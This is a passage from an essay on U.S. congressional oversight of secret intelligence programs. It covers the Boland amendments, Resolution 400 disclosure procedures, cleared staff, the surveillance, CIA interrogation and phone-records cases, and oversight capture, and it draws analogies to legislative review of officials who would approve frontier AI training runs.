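Congress found it much harder to restrict the CIA's support for the contras in Nicaragua, which began in 1981. Edward Boland, who chaired the House intelligence committee, wrote a series of restrictions on it. The first, in December 1982, barred the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money "for the purpose of" overthrowing Nicaragua's government or provoking a military exchange between Nicaragua and Honduras. The House passed it 411 to 0. The administration kept paying the contras, arguing that its purpose was to stop weapons from reaching rebels in El Salvador.

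Congress then capped the spending for fiscal year 1984 at $24 million. In the spring of 1984, senators discovered that the CIA had helped mine Nicaragua's harbors, and Barry Goldwater, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee, sent Director Casey a furious letter. In October 1984 Congress passed the strictest version, which prohibited the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from using their funds to support military operations in Nicaragua, directly or indirectly.

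The CIA largely withdrew, and the National Security Council staff took over. Oliver North, a Marine officer on that staff, organized weapons deliveries with money from Saudi Arabia, private donors and eventually arms sales to Iran. Defenders of the scheme argued that the council was not an intelligence agency and that Congress had not appropriated the money.

When reporters began writing about North in 1985, Lee Hamilton, Boland's successor as chair, asked the White House whether the stories were true. The national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, assured him in writing that the staff was obeying the law. North gave committee members a similar assurance in August 1986, and the committee dropped the matter. The following year, North admitted that he had misled them. By then Congress had reversed its policy, voting in October 1986 to give the contras $100 million.

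The ban forced the CIA out of its leading role and left the contras dependent on donors. But it controlled only the money Congress supplied, and the committee responsible for enforcing it relied on assurances from the people evading it.

This limit would matter even more for compute. Private companies pay for most frontier training runs, so legislators could not stop those runs by refusing to fund them. They could cut a public keyholder's budget, but that might only leave it with fewer people to examine the next application. A law that let keyholders sign only under certain conditions would be closer to what Boland wanted, if chips enforced the signatures and someone checked that the conditions were met.

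### Subpoenas and nominations

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Under Resolution 400, the Senate committee must authorize a subpoena before the chair, the vice chair or a member designated by the chair can sign it. The majority party has only one more vote than the minority, so one majority member voting with the minority can be enough to authorize it. Enforcement is slower because the committee must hear the recipient's objections and vote to ask the full Senate for a contempt citation, and a court fight can follow.

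The minority has more influence over the start of an investigation. Under the 2025 rules, five members can ask either the chair or the vice chair to authorize one. Five members can also demand a special meeting, and call it themselves if the chair does not do so within seven days. These powers are useful to members who already suspect something, but a vice chair who has received a restricted briefing would have to give four colleagues a reason to sign the request.

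In practice the committees usually bargain. The CIA's *The Agency and the Hill*, Snider's history of the agency's dealings with Congress, describes how Boland wrote to Director Stansfield Turner in 1977 that no information should be off limits to his committee as a matter of principle. Turner replied that he could not share some details. They settled on briefings for Boland and senior staff about especially sensitive matters. The next year the committee asked about intelligence agreements with foreign governments and, after several months, accepted general descriptions that did not identify the foreign service or the nature of the cooperation.

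By 1994 the Senate committee could report that failures to arrange access were extremely rare. But the same account shows that the committees routinely narrowed their requests, and those failures would not include any material that an agency had persuaded them not to request.

Senators, unlike House members, can sometimes get more from an agency by delaying a nomination. The Senate confirms the heads of the main agencies, and any senator can place a hold, an informal threat to object when party leaders try to schedule a quick vote. The leaders can overcome a hold, but doing so takes floor time. In the committee, a nomination normally waits at least 14 days unless the chair and vice chair both agree to move faster.

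In 2007 Senator Ron Wyden placed a hold on John Rizzo, the nominee for CIA general counsel, over his views on a legal opinion about interrogation, and Rizzo withdrew. In 2013 senators used John Brennan's nomination as CIA director to press the White House for secret legal opinions on killing American citizens abroad. The White House gave the opinions to the committee, and the Senate confirmed Brennan. A senator can use a hold without revealing the secret that prompted it, but only when the president needs someone confirmed.

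### Closing the doors

Either chamber can clear the galleries and debate in secret. In the Senate, if one senator moves to close the doors and another seconds the motion, the Senate must close them at once, without debate. The Gang of Eight always includes two senators from the minority party, so those two could force a closed session on the day of their briefing. They would then be sharing the secret with up to 98 colleagues, any of whom might tell others. A majority can also vote to reopen the doors at any time.

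In the House, a member who claims to have confidential information can make a similar motion, but it needs a majority. The Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate* counts 57 closed Senate sessions from 1929 to 2014 and only four in the House since 1830. Senate Democrats forced a closed session over Iraq without warning in November 2005. House members voted down a request for a closed session on Iraq war intelligence in 2006, and three more during debate on an intelligence bill in 2007.

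A closed session can't stop an operation either, but members can use it to prepare a vote that does, as they did over Angola. They can also argue about the facts with colleagues who have heard the same account.

### Publishing a secret under Resolution 400

Section 8 of Resolution 400 allows the Senate to publish classified information even if the president objects. It works like this:

1. Any member of the committee asks for a vote on disclosure, and the committee must meet within five days.
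2. A majority decides that disclosure would serve the public interest. If the executive branch supplied the information, classified it and wants it kept secret, the remaining steps apply.
3. The committee notifies the Senate's majority and minority leaders and consults them before it notifies the president. The Senate added this step in 2004.
4. The president has five days to object. The objection must be personal and in writing, give reasons, and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. If no objection arrives, the committee may publish.
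5. After an objection, the committee can refer the question to the full Senate by majority vote, or the two party leaders can do so together. Nobody has to refer it, and there is no deadline.
6. If the committee votes to refer, its chair reports the matter by the next day on which the Senate meets. On the fourth meeting day after that report, the Senate goes into closed session. The leaders can agree on an earlier date.
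7. By the end of the ninth meeting day, the Senate votes in public, without debate and without revealing the information. It can approve disclosure, forbid it, or return all or part of the matter to the committee for a final decision.

The fixed periods add up to roughly ten calendar days and ten days on which the Senate meets, so the process could easily take a month. It can also stall indefinitely at the fifth step. If the president objects, the objection stands unless a committee majority or both party leaders want to continue.

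The Anchorage Daily News (2013) reported that nobody had used the provision in nearly 40 years. *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014), a post on the congressional law blog Point of Order, found that the full Senate had apparently never voted under it. There is no public sign that it has done so since. Even for its study of CIA detention, the committee negotiated with the executive branch over what to publish.

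Critics quoted by the Anchorage paper saw this as proof that Congress would not challenge the agencies' claims of secrecy. The Senate committee explained in 1994 that it had always reached agreement with the executive branch and that no president had ever formally objected. Both explanations fit a record of no votes. The resolution's drafters expected deadlocks to be rare, and a threat of disclosure can work without anyone carrying it out. But several senators complained for years that they could not warn the public about the bulk collection of telephone records. Any who sat on the committee could have demanded a vote within five days, though they would presumably have lost because most of their colleagues supported the program.

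The House committee has a similar rule and used it in 2018. Its Republican majority voted to release a memo criticizing how the FBI had obtained permission to monitor a former Trump campaign adviser. President Trump approved the release four days later. When the committee voted to publish the Democrats' reply, he declined to declassify it as written, and a redacted version came out two weeks later. So the procedure can work quickly when disclosure suits the president and the committee's majority, though it was designed mainly for other situations.

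### Reading a secret into the record

A member can also ignore the procedure and reveal classified information in a speech in either chamber. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause prevents prosecutors and courts from punishing the member for that speech, because nobody may question members of Congress "in any other Place" about what they say there.

The leading case began on June 29, 1971, when Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska called a night meeting of a subcommittee on public buildings. He read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and placed the rest in the subcommittee's record. He also arranged for Beacon Press to publish the papers as a book. A federal grand jury then subpoenaed one of his aides.

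In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the clause protected Gravel for what he did at the meeting. It also protected the aide for any act that would have been legislative if the senator had done it himself. But the clause did not cover the deal with Beacon Press, because private publication was not part of the Senate's work. A member therefore can't be prosecuted for reading a secret on the Senate floor, but could be prosecuted for handing the same document to a newspaper.

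The clause does not protect members from discipline by their own chamber. Under Resolution 400, the ethics committee must investigate unauthorized disclosures of the intelligence committee's information, and it can recommend censure, removal from the committee or expulsion. Expulsion takes a two-thirds vote. Aides can lose their jobs. Before House members may see classified information, they must swear not to disclose it without authorization, but senators take no such oath, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026).

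The Senate never disciplined Gravel. Losing access is probably the more realistic threat for most members, since the committee chairs warn that anyone who fails to protect secrets will have to leave. Some have left, either after breaking the rules or because they no longer wanted to be bound by them.

The same immunity would cover a member who read hazardous AI information aloud. If a keyholder had approved a reckless run, a speech revealing this might do a lot of good. But if the member also read out the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, those prompts would remain public even if the Senate expelled the member.

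### Does a briefing make members complicit?

Richard Helms, who ran the CIA from 1966 to 1973, said that when an operation was "dicey, tricky, or might fail," he wanted to "hold hands" with Congress. He described taking the documents for a proposal to Senator Richard Russell, who oversaw the agency. Before Helms got very far, Russell would ask whether he really thought they should do it. Helms would say yes, and Russell would reply, "Well, that's good enough for me." Helms insisted that he wanted advice and was not trying to escape responsibility. Even so, Russell's consent gave him political cover with almost no scrutiny.

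Critics think this is largely the purpose of secret briefings. When newspapers exposed President George W. Bush's warrantless surveillance in December 2005, he defended it partly by saying that congressional leaders had received more than a dozen briefings. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the vice chair of the Senate committee, responded by releasing a handwritten letter, which he had sent to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003 while keeping a sealed copy. He had written that, without staff or outside advice, he could not fully evaluate the program, much less endorse it, but the program had continued.

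Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chair, responded that a senator has significant tools for influencing the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools."

Roberts was right that Rockefeller had other options. With one other senator's support he could have forced a closed session, and he could have read the letter aloud on the Senate floor without fear of prosecution. But either would have revealed the program to people the president had chosen not to tell, based on a briefing Rockefeller could not check. It seems unfair to call a member complicit for hesitating over that. The charge is much stronger against a full committee that knows about a program for years, has staff to study it and votes for its budget every year.

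An essay reposted by the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights finds no evidence that the committees ever used their powers to prevent, seriously modify or end Timber Sycamore, the CIA's program to arm Syrian rebels. That is slightly too harsh, because Reuters reported in July 2013 that the committees were holding up the plan over their doubts, and the *Washington Post* reported in 2015 that the House committee had voted to cut the program's funds by as much as a fifth. Still, the program continued until President Trump ended it in 2017.

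Defenders of private briefings reply that successful objections mostly stay secret. If a member talks a president out of a bad idea, there is nothing for a reporter to expose, so the public record probably exaggerates how often members fail. The argument is reasonable, but members who never objected can use it too. Rockefeller could prove that he had objected only because he wrote the objection down and kept a copy. Legislators who review keyholders' decisions could get similar proof by filing a formal, dated dissent, which would stay sealed with the file until the file becomes public.

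## Cleared staff, and what overseers failed to learn in three secret programs

Senator Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not judge the surveillance program because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and secrecy rules kept him from asking anyone who was. Few legislators are experts in the programs they oversee, so they normally depend on cleared staff, legislative employees who hold security clearances and may read classified material for members. In three secret programs after 2001, staff access ranged from almost nothing to more than six million pages of CIA records, and comparing the programs suggests how much difference such staff can make.

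### Who gets a clearance

Members of Congress can see classified information because of the office they hold, but their aides need clearances, according to *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. A member or committee chair starts the process by deciding that a job requires a clearance. House requests go to the Sergeant at Arms, and Senate requests go to the director of Senate Security. The executive branch then conducts the usual background investigation.

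According to the Congressional Research Service, each House member may have two cleared aides in their own office, and neither may see sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which covers intelligence sources and methods and the analysis drawn from them. Much of what the intelligence committees handle is therefore closed to these aides, even those with a top secret clearance. The House also won't process clearance requests during a retiring member's last year, though such members may be the most willing to ask awkward questions.

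Senators' offices used to have a similar problem. During the debate on the 2020 budget, Senator Chris Murphy said about 280 Senate staffers had SCI access but only 37 of the 100 senators could call on one of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Classified Access Opposed by McConnell Gets Renewed Senate Push*. Mitch McConnell, then the majority leader, blocked Murphy's first attempt to change this. In November 2021 his successor, Chuck Schumer, announced that every senator could choose one aide to apply for SCI access, in addition to the existing allotments (The Hill's *Senators' personal office staffers to get top security clearance* (2021)). First Branch Forecast's *Senate Personal Offices Now Allowed a Staffer With TS/SCI Clearance* (2021) described broad bipartisan support for the change.

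The House still bars its members' personal aides from SCI. In *Protect Democracy's Anne Tindall testifies before the House Modernization Committee*, Tindall (2021) asked the House to let each intelligence committee member have one aide with that access. Cost is not a serious obstacle. POGO's 2018 testimony, *Need for Expanded Clearances for Congressional Staffers*, estimated that clearing an aide for every member of the three House panels that handle the most intelligence would cost at most $100,000 a year. It also cites a Pentagon estimate that 431 congressional staffers, including some at Congress's audit agency, held SCI clearances in 1978. Intelligence agencies then pressed Congress to reduce the number. POGO could not find a current public figure.

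### Who decides what they read

Cleared aides can read a document only if someone decides that they have a need to know. The *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025), printed in the Congressional Record, gives that decision to the committee and its two staff directors for material the committee already has. Every member may read every paper the committee receives, and the staff director keeps a numbered register of the classified ones. These rules give fairly generous access, but only to what an agency has sent.

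Aides outside the committee depend more on the executive branch for access. Murphy's earlier proposal, which he withdrew, would have let the agency holding the material decide whether a senator's aide needed it, according to POGO (2020). In the House, the executive branch can ask the intelligence committee to limit what other members and their staff see. The committee also decides whether a visiting member may bring a cleared aide or take notes.

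The two intelligence committees assign staff differently. Since 2004, the Senate committee has had to employ one staffer of each member's choosing, known as a designee, in addition to the staff who work for the chair and vice chair. A junior senator who doubts a program can therefore ask a cleared person to look into it. On the House committee, the chair and ranking member hire everyone, so a member who disagrees with both has no staffer to assign to look into a program. The *Rules of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* also let the House chair approve investigations, choose their staff after consulting the ranking member, and end investigations at any time.

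Each committee employs a few dozen people. According to McClatchy, 132 people worked for the Senate committee and 135 for the House committee between 2001 and 2017, not counting clerks, administrators and press officers. More than 50 of the Senate staffers and nearly 50 of the House staffers had intelligence backgrounds.

That experience helps because agencies often answer only the questions they are asked. Former representative Jane Harman said of the briefings, "You have to play 20 questions," as quoted in POGO's *Congress Must Strengthen National Security Oversight*. Someone who has worked inside an agency is more likely to know which office keeps the relevant file and what it calls the program.

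### The right to counsel

Kathleen Clark, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, made the fullest argument for letting staff into restricted briefings in *Congress's Right to Counsel in Intelligence Oversight* (2011). By "counsel" she means expert advice of any kind, not only legal. She argues that for decades congressional leaders have gone along when the executive branch told them not to share certain information with their staff, even staff with high-level clearances, and that this leaves members unable to understand or analyze important programs. She adds that past disclosures by Congress suggest members, more than staff, are the main risk to secrecy.

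Clark's modest remedy is for the committees to adopt a rule confirming that their leaders may share a restricted briefing with cleared staff when oversight requires it. *Gravel v. United States* offers some support, because it extended a senator's protection to his aide. But that case concerned immunity from prosecution and did not establish a right to see secrets.

Point of Order's *Kathleen Clark on the "Right to Counsel" in Intelligence Oversight* (2011) broadly agrees with Clark but treats covert action separately. For other sensitive programs, the four committee leaders could consult designated staff by default, and an agency would have to justify any tighter limit before the briefing. For covert action, the leaders would notify the executive branch before telling staff. Such operations are often brief and unusually dangerous, like the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

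The executive branch has several arguments for excluding staff. Each extra person who knows a secret might leak it or be recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Unlike members of Congress, aides are not elected and cannot be voted out. Presidents also claim constitutional authority over national security information, which would let them decide whether an aide gets access. When Congress asks for internal legal opinions, officials add that government lawyers will advise less candidly if they expect critics to read their work.

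These positions have not depended much on party. Clark (2010), in *A New Era of Openness?*, compared what the Bush and Obama administrations said about four years of intelligence bills. Both administrations opposed telling the full committees about every covert action or giving Congress their internal legal advice.

Vicki Divoll rejects the constitutional claim in *The "Full Access Doctrine"* (2013). She argues that, apart from a narrow executive privilege, only Congress's own laws and rules can limit what it learns about intelligence. Divoll had been a CIA lawyer before serving as the Senate committee's general counsel from 2001 to 2003. When a journalist asked her in 2013 how the committee worked, the committee stopped her from answering on the record, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (2013).

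The case for excluding staff, like the case for telling only the Gang of Eight, is much weaker when a program continues for years, especially if its legality is in doubt. Clearing one lawyer barely increases the number of people who know about the program, and that lawyer may be the only person on the legislature's side who can follow the legal argument.

### Technical advice

A lawyer can assess a legal opinion but may not know whether a surveillance system collects only what its operators claim. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, is the obvious place for Congress to seek technical help. It employs engineers and scientists, some with clearances, and has had a science and technology team since 2019. But it has little access to the central work of the intelligence agencies.

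The Justice Department argued in 1988 that the GAO had no authority to review intelligence activities. In 2010 Congress ordered the Director of National Intelligence to write a directive on the GAO's access. The 2011 directive conceded that the GAO had some authority, but told agencies that for audits of "core" intelligence activities, they should generally not give it information within the intelligence committees' purview. McClanahan (2024), a national security lawyer who testified to House appropriators, called this interpretation severely restrictive. Under it, the auditors mostly cannot examine the subjects on which the committees most need independent help.

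Congress once had another source of advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, a small agency it created in 1972 with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans on its board. The agency's staff worked with outside experts and could study classified programs. Its 1988 study of President Reagan's planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, found a significant probability that the system's software would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. The Pentagon's classification review delayed publication, and the public version left out three chapters.

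The new Republican majority stopped funding the office in 1995. Critics had complained that its reports took too long and duplicated other agencies' work. A report that takes 18 months would not help a member decide whether to object to an operation planned for next week. But the office gave Congress people who could test a technical claim without depending on the agency that made it. Congress never repealed the office's founding law, so it could restore the office by funding it again.

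In the late 1990s the Senate committee also set up an advisory group of scientists and technologists with security clearances. The group warned that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was falling behind changes in technology. A similar group might help compute keyholders, whose files would probably contain statistical forecasts and test results that no lawyer could check alone. No keyholder has yet produced such a file, so this suggestion is based on reasoning about the design.

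### Three programs compared

| | Warrantless surveillance | CIA detention and interrogation | Telephone records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who in Congress knew | A few leaders until 2006 | Committee leaders and a few aides until September 2006 | Both intelligence committees; other members had limited access |
| What officials told them | An outline, without the legal opinions | Disputed early accounts, then many inaccurate claims | That the NSA collected call records in bulk under secret court orders |
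| Could staff check it? | Almost no staff knew of it | Only after the CIA opened its records, mostly from 2009 | Committee staff could, but most members' own aides could not |
| How the public learned | Press report, December 2005 | Press reports, a presidential speech in 2006, then a committee study in 2014 | Edward Snowden's leak, June 2013 |

### Warrantless surveillance

In October 2001 President Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without a warrant from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally approves such surveillance. The authorization also covered bulk collection of records about calls and emails. Five inspectors general later counted about 49 briefings on the program for members of Congress and staff through January 2007, only 17 of them before the program became public.

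The administration argued that these early briefings satisfied its duty to inform Congress. According to a 2009 memo by Eric Rosenbach and Aki Peritz for Harvard's Belfer Center, its case was that officials had briefed the leaders repeatedly, the law allowed "due regard" for protecting secrets, and presidents commonly told only committee leaders about similar activities. Members who wanted full briefings replied that the law allowed briefings to be limited to a small group only for covert action. Their argument was good because the statutory definition of covert action excludes activities meant mainly to collect intelligence. The next administration's nominees for Director of National Intelligence and CIA director also told the Senate that the program had not been covert action, as the Federation of American Scientists noted.

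Rockefeller wrote his letter on July 17, 2003, the day of one of these briefings. The briefing had reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search enormous amounts of personal data for signs of terrorism, which Congress was then trying to stop. He was right to suspect that the NSA program involved more than targeted wiretaps, but in the letter he could only express concern about "profound oversight issues." He did not identify a legal or technical error because he lacked the documents and advisers he needed to find one. He later said that nobody had addressed his concerns.

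The legal argument had serious errors. John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, had written the opinions supporting the program, and for more than a year he was the only lawyer in his office allowed to know about it. After he left in 2003, his successors found that he had described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately. He had also failed to discuss the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, the leading precedent on presidents who act against the will of Congress.

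In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify that the whole program was lawful. The White House called in congressional leaders, and its counsel, Alberto Gonzales, later testified that they had agreed the program should continue. Several Democrats at the meeting denied this. Bush renewed the program without the department's approval, then changed part of it after senior officials threatened to resign.

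Clark argues that opinions this weak could survive only because so few people read them. The dates support her, since new lawyers in the same department found the problems within months. A cleared lawyer working for Congress might have found some of them too, but only by reading the opinions. Several committees asked for the opinions after the *New York Times* exposed the program in December 2005, and the administration refused, so a clearance alone would not have given that lawyer access.

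The administration began briefing a seven-member Senate subcommittee in March 2006 and the full intelligence committees that May, more than four years after the program began.

### Detention and interrogation

On September 17, 2001, Bush authorized the CIA to capture and detain suspected terrorists. The agency held them in secret prisons abroad. From August 2002, its interrogators used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques", including prolonged sleep deprivation and waterboarding, in which water poured over a cloth on the face makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning.

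The CIA first described its interrogation techniques to committee leaders in September 2002, after it had already used them on Abu Zubaydah, its first important prisoner. According to an agency chart, Nancy Pelosi, then the House committee's senior Democrat, learned which techniques interrogators had used. Pelosi says officials told her the CIA was not using waterboarding. Porter Goss, the Republican chair, attended the same briefing and supports the CIA's account.

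The chart was less reliable about Bob Graham, who then chaired the Senate committee. It listed four briefings for him, but Graham kept detailed daily notebooks and could find only one of the four in them. The CIA conceded that he was right about the other three.

Some staff attended these early briefings, as Point of Order points out, so the absence of aides cannot explain the whole dispute. Aides who hear the same oral account as a member, and have no documents to compare with it, cannot check it much better than the member can. Graham had wanted committee staff to examine the interrogations themselves, but he gave up the chair in January 2003. According to a CIA memo on a briefing the next month, his successor, Pat Roberts, saw no reason to pursue the idea. Roberts later accused Rockefeller of "feigning helplessness."

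Harman, who had replaced Pelosi on the House committee, wrote to the CIA in February 2003. She asked whether the president had approved the techniques and urged the agency not to destroy its interrogation videotapes. The CIA's reply did not directly answer her question, and the agency destroyed the tapes in November 2005. The full committees learned of the techniques only in September 2006, shortly before Bush publicly acknowledged the prisons.

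**The committee's study**

In December 2007 the *New York Times* reported the destruction of the tapes. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, told the Senate committee that written cables were an adequate record of the interrogations, and he let a few staff members read them. Their summary, which the committee received in February 2009, described treatment far harsher than the CIA had suggested in its briefings. On March 5 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the whole program.

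Leon Panetta, Hayden's successor, agreed to provide the documents on the condition that committee staff read them in a building the CIA leased in Virginia, on a computer network the CIA had set up. Agency contractors would review each document before releasing it. The CIA eventually provided more than six million pages, at first without an index, and a handful of investigators spent several years reading them.

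Republican staff withdrew in 2009 after the attorney general widened a criminal inquiry into the interrogations. Because of that inquiry, the CIA did not make its employees available for interviews, so the remaining staff worked from cables, emails, memos and records of earlier interviews by the CIA's inspector general.

The committee approved the study in December 2012 by 9 votes to 6. It ran to more than 6,700 pages and about 38,000 footnotes. Two years later, on December 9, 2014, the committee published a summary of roughly 500 pages with redactions. The rest is still secret. The main findings were these:

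- The CIA had held at least 119 people, of whom at least 26 did not meet its own standard for detention. It had used the enhanced techniques on at least 39.
- The techniques were not an effective way to get accurate information or cooperation. The staff checked the 20 successes that the CIA had cited most often and found each claim wrong in some fundamental respect.
- Interrogations and conditions were much more brutal than the CIA had told policymakers.
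- The agency repeatedly gave inaccurate information to the Justice Department, the White House and Congress.

An appendix to the summary compared Hayden's 2007 testimony to the committee with the CIA's own records, claim by claim, for more than 30 pages. For example, Hayden told the committee that the CIA had held fewer than 100 prisoners. In January 2009 an officer told him the figure was at least 112, then wrote in an email that Hayden had instructed him to keep it at 98. Hayden later said he had wanted the officer to settle the correct number and give it to the next director.

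In its June 2013 reply, the CIA accepted that it had been unprepared to run prisons, had managed the program badly at first and had failed to hold people accountable. But it insisted that prisoners who underwent the techniques had provided valuable intelligence, and it denied having systematically misled anyone. John Brennan, its director by 2014, said that nobody could know whether the same information would have come without the techniques. In a long dissent, Republican members of the committee criticized the lack of interviews and defended the program's results.

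The lack of interviews is a fair criticism of the study, particularly where it makes claims about what officials intended. Interviews matter much less for counting prisoners, or for checking whether a cable written at the time supports what a director told Congress five years later.

**The search of the committee's computers**

The CIA controlled the building and network, which let its personnel remove files that the investigators could already read. They removed 870 documents or pages in February 2010 and about 50 more in May. When staff noticed that files were missing, the CIA blamed its contractors and then the White House, which denied giving any such order, according to Point of Order's *Chris Donesa on the SSCI/CIA Dispute*. An agency official apologized on May 17, and the committee received a promise that it would not happen again (Point of Order's *Is SSCI Following the Senate Rules?*).

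Later that year the investigators found drafts of a document now known as the Panetta Review, in which CIA employees had summarized the same records for their director. Some of its conclusions matched the committee's. The overlap became embarrassing in 2013, when the agency's official reply disputed points its own employees had apparently accepted. Committee staff took part of the review to a safe in the Senate, fearing that it too would disappear. The CIA said the staff had no right to have it.

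In January 2014 CIA personnel searched the committee's side of the network and read some of the staff's emails. The agency's inspector general referred the search to the Justice Department as a possible crime. In February the CIA's acting general counsel made his own referral, accusing the committee's staff of illegal hacking. A speaker told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2016) that the general counsel's name appeared more than 1,600 times in the study the staff were writing.

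Brennan at first dismissed the accusation against the agency. That July the inspector general concluded that five employees, two of them lawyers, had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department declined to pursue either referral. A board that Brennan appointed then recommended no punishment, partly because the CIA and the committee had never clearly agreed on who controlled the network. That finding may be convenient for the agency, but the arrangement did have a basic flaw, because the investigators worked on a system owned by the agency they were investigating.

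### Telephone records

The bulk collection of telephone records began as part of the surveillance program of 2001. In May 2006 the administration moved it under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, relying on section 215 of the Patriot Act. That section let investigators obtain business records relevant to a terrorism inquiry, and the court accepted that nearly everyone's call records could be relevant. Every day, major phone companies gave the NSA the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not the conversations.

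Both intelligence committees and their cleared staff knew about this program, but other members had less opportunity to learn about it. Before Congress renewed section 215 in 2010, the Justice Department prepared a short classified paper that members of both chambers could read in a secure room. The department provided an updated paper in 2011, but the House committee offered briefings instead of passing it on to the rest of the House. House members could not have their personal aides study the program, because none of those aides had SCI access. Talking Points Memo reported complaints that members often could not bring their more technical staff to classified briefings.

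Even the court was misinformed for a time. In 2009 the Justice Department told it that the NSA had been automatically comparing new call records with a list of 17,835 phone numbers, only 1,935 of which met the standard of suspicion the court required. NSA officials explained that nobody at the agency had fully understood the whole system. A few committee staffers would probably not notice such an error from briefings when the system's operators had missed it.

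Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate committee, objected to the program but could not describe it in public. In May 2011 he told the Senate that when Americans discover how their government is interpreting the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry," but hardly anyone outside the committees knew what he meant.

At a public hearing on March 12, 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans." Clapper answered, "No, sir," then added, "Not wittingly." Wyden's staff had sent him the question the day before. They contacted his office afterward to let him correct the answer, but he didn't change it.

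Many people at the hearing, including committee members, had reason to know that the answer was false, but none of them corrected it publicly. On June 5 the *Guardian* published a secret court order, leaked by the NSA contractor Snowden, for records from Verizon. Clapper first said he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could. Later that month he wrote to the committee that his answer had been "clearly erroneous" and said he had not been thinking of section 215.

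The program soon became public, and people who had not already accepted the claims made for it could examine them. NSA officials had credited the agency's surveillance programs with helping to disrupt 54 terrorist plots. When senators pressed them, the officials conceded that very few of those cases depended on the telephone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency whose members and staff could read the classified files, reported in January 2014 that it could not find one case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference. Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015, after an appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorized it.

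### What access to the files changed

The early briefings on surveillance and interrogation each led to a worried letter from one member and no change. The Senate committee learned far more about interrogation because its staff eventually read the cables. The staff could compare a director's testimony with what his officers had written at the time, which no member could have done during a briefing. In 2015 Congress restricted all government interrogators to the techniques in the Army's field manual, and supporters of the law relied heavily on the committee's study.

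But the staff's work came too late to protect any of the prisoners. President Obama had closed the program in January 2009, six weeks before the committee voted to investigate.

Staff can sometimes help while a program is still running. Wyden and Senator Mark Udall say they spent much of 2011 pressing the NSA for evidence that a separate program, the bulk collection of email records, was useful. They say officials could not provide it. The NSA ended the program that year but cited operational reasons, so the senators' influence on the decision is uncertain. They had no such success with telephone records.

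Expert staff also cannot check documents they never receive. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a Senate committee staffer wrote in 1992 that overseers had to rely on information from the agencies they oversaw. The detention study had the same limitation, even with six million pages. The White House held back about 9,400 further documents while it considered whether executive privilege applied. The committee never received them, and no one could recover the interrogation tapes.

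A keyholder law could avoid part of this problem by requiring each keyholder, when voting on a training run, to send the legislature a complete copy of the file. Staff would read the copy on the legislature's own computers, where nobody at the agency could later remove a page. Staff still could not see a test result the developer had left out of the file.

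## How overseers come to side with the agencies they oversee

Access to secret files helps only if legislators want to find the problems in them. According to a CIA memo, Senator Pat Roberts saw no reason for committee staff to examine the agency's interrogations. He may honestly have believed the program was sound, or he may have been captured, serving the agency he was meant to check. An outsider would struggle to tell which, since either can produce a committee that raises no objections and approves the agency's budget.

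Legislators honestly agree with an agency if they have looked for the evidence against its program and would oppose the program if that evidence were strong, even when they never vote against it. Captured legislators avoid looking for that evidence or make excuses for what they find. Researchers can't observe this difference directly, so they need comparisons, such as how the same members treat similar conduct under a president of the other party, or what they do after learning that an agency misled them.

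Capture can come about in at least four ways, which leave different traces.

| Route | How it works | Evidence of capture | Evidence of honest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the agency for information | Members hear mostly from the agency and adopt its view | Few outside witnesses; members repeat a claim after records contradict it | Members checked the claim against documents or independent experts |
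| Support for the mission, or spending at home | Members who like the program, or whose voters work on it, seek seats on the committee | Members push for expansion and neglect the risks | Members also cut failing projects, including those at home |
| Weak electoral reward | Secret work wins few votes, so members spend little time on it and defer | Unread documents, few hearings, quick departures | Members did the reading before they deferred |
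| Party loyalty | Members protect a president of their own party | Scrutiny rises and falls with party control | Members apply the same standard to both parties |

Researchers can partly measure capture by counting who testifies. *Called to Testify* (2025), a study of congressional oversight of the armed forces, covers more than 6,500 witness appearances before the House Armed Services Committee since 1975 and counts how many of the witnesses were government civilians, military officers or outside experts. A similar count for the intelligence committees would show how often members hear from people the agencies do not employ. But most of those committees' hearings are closed, so a low number of outside witnesses might reflect secrecy more than capture.

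Party loyalty differs from the other routes because it leads members to protect the president, whose interests can conflict with those of the agency's staff. It still counts as capture here because the president decides on covert actions, so the committees should be checking the president too.

### A committee for the atom

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1946 to 1977) is the closest case of legislators overseeing a technology that was both secret and extremely dangerous. During the Second World War, almost nobody in Congress knew about the atomic bomb. Officials hid the bomb's funding in several agencies' budgets, and four committee chairs approved it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 history of the joint committee.

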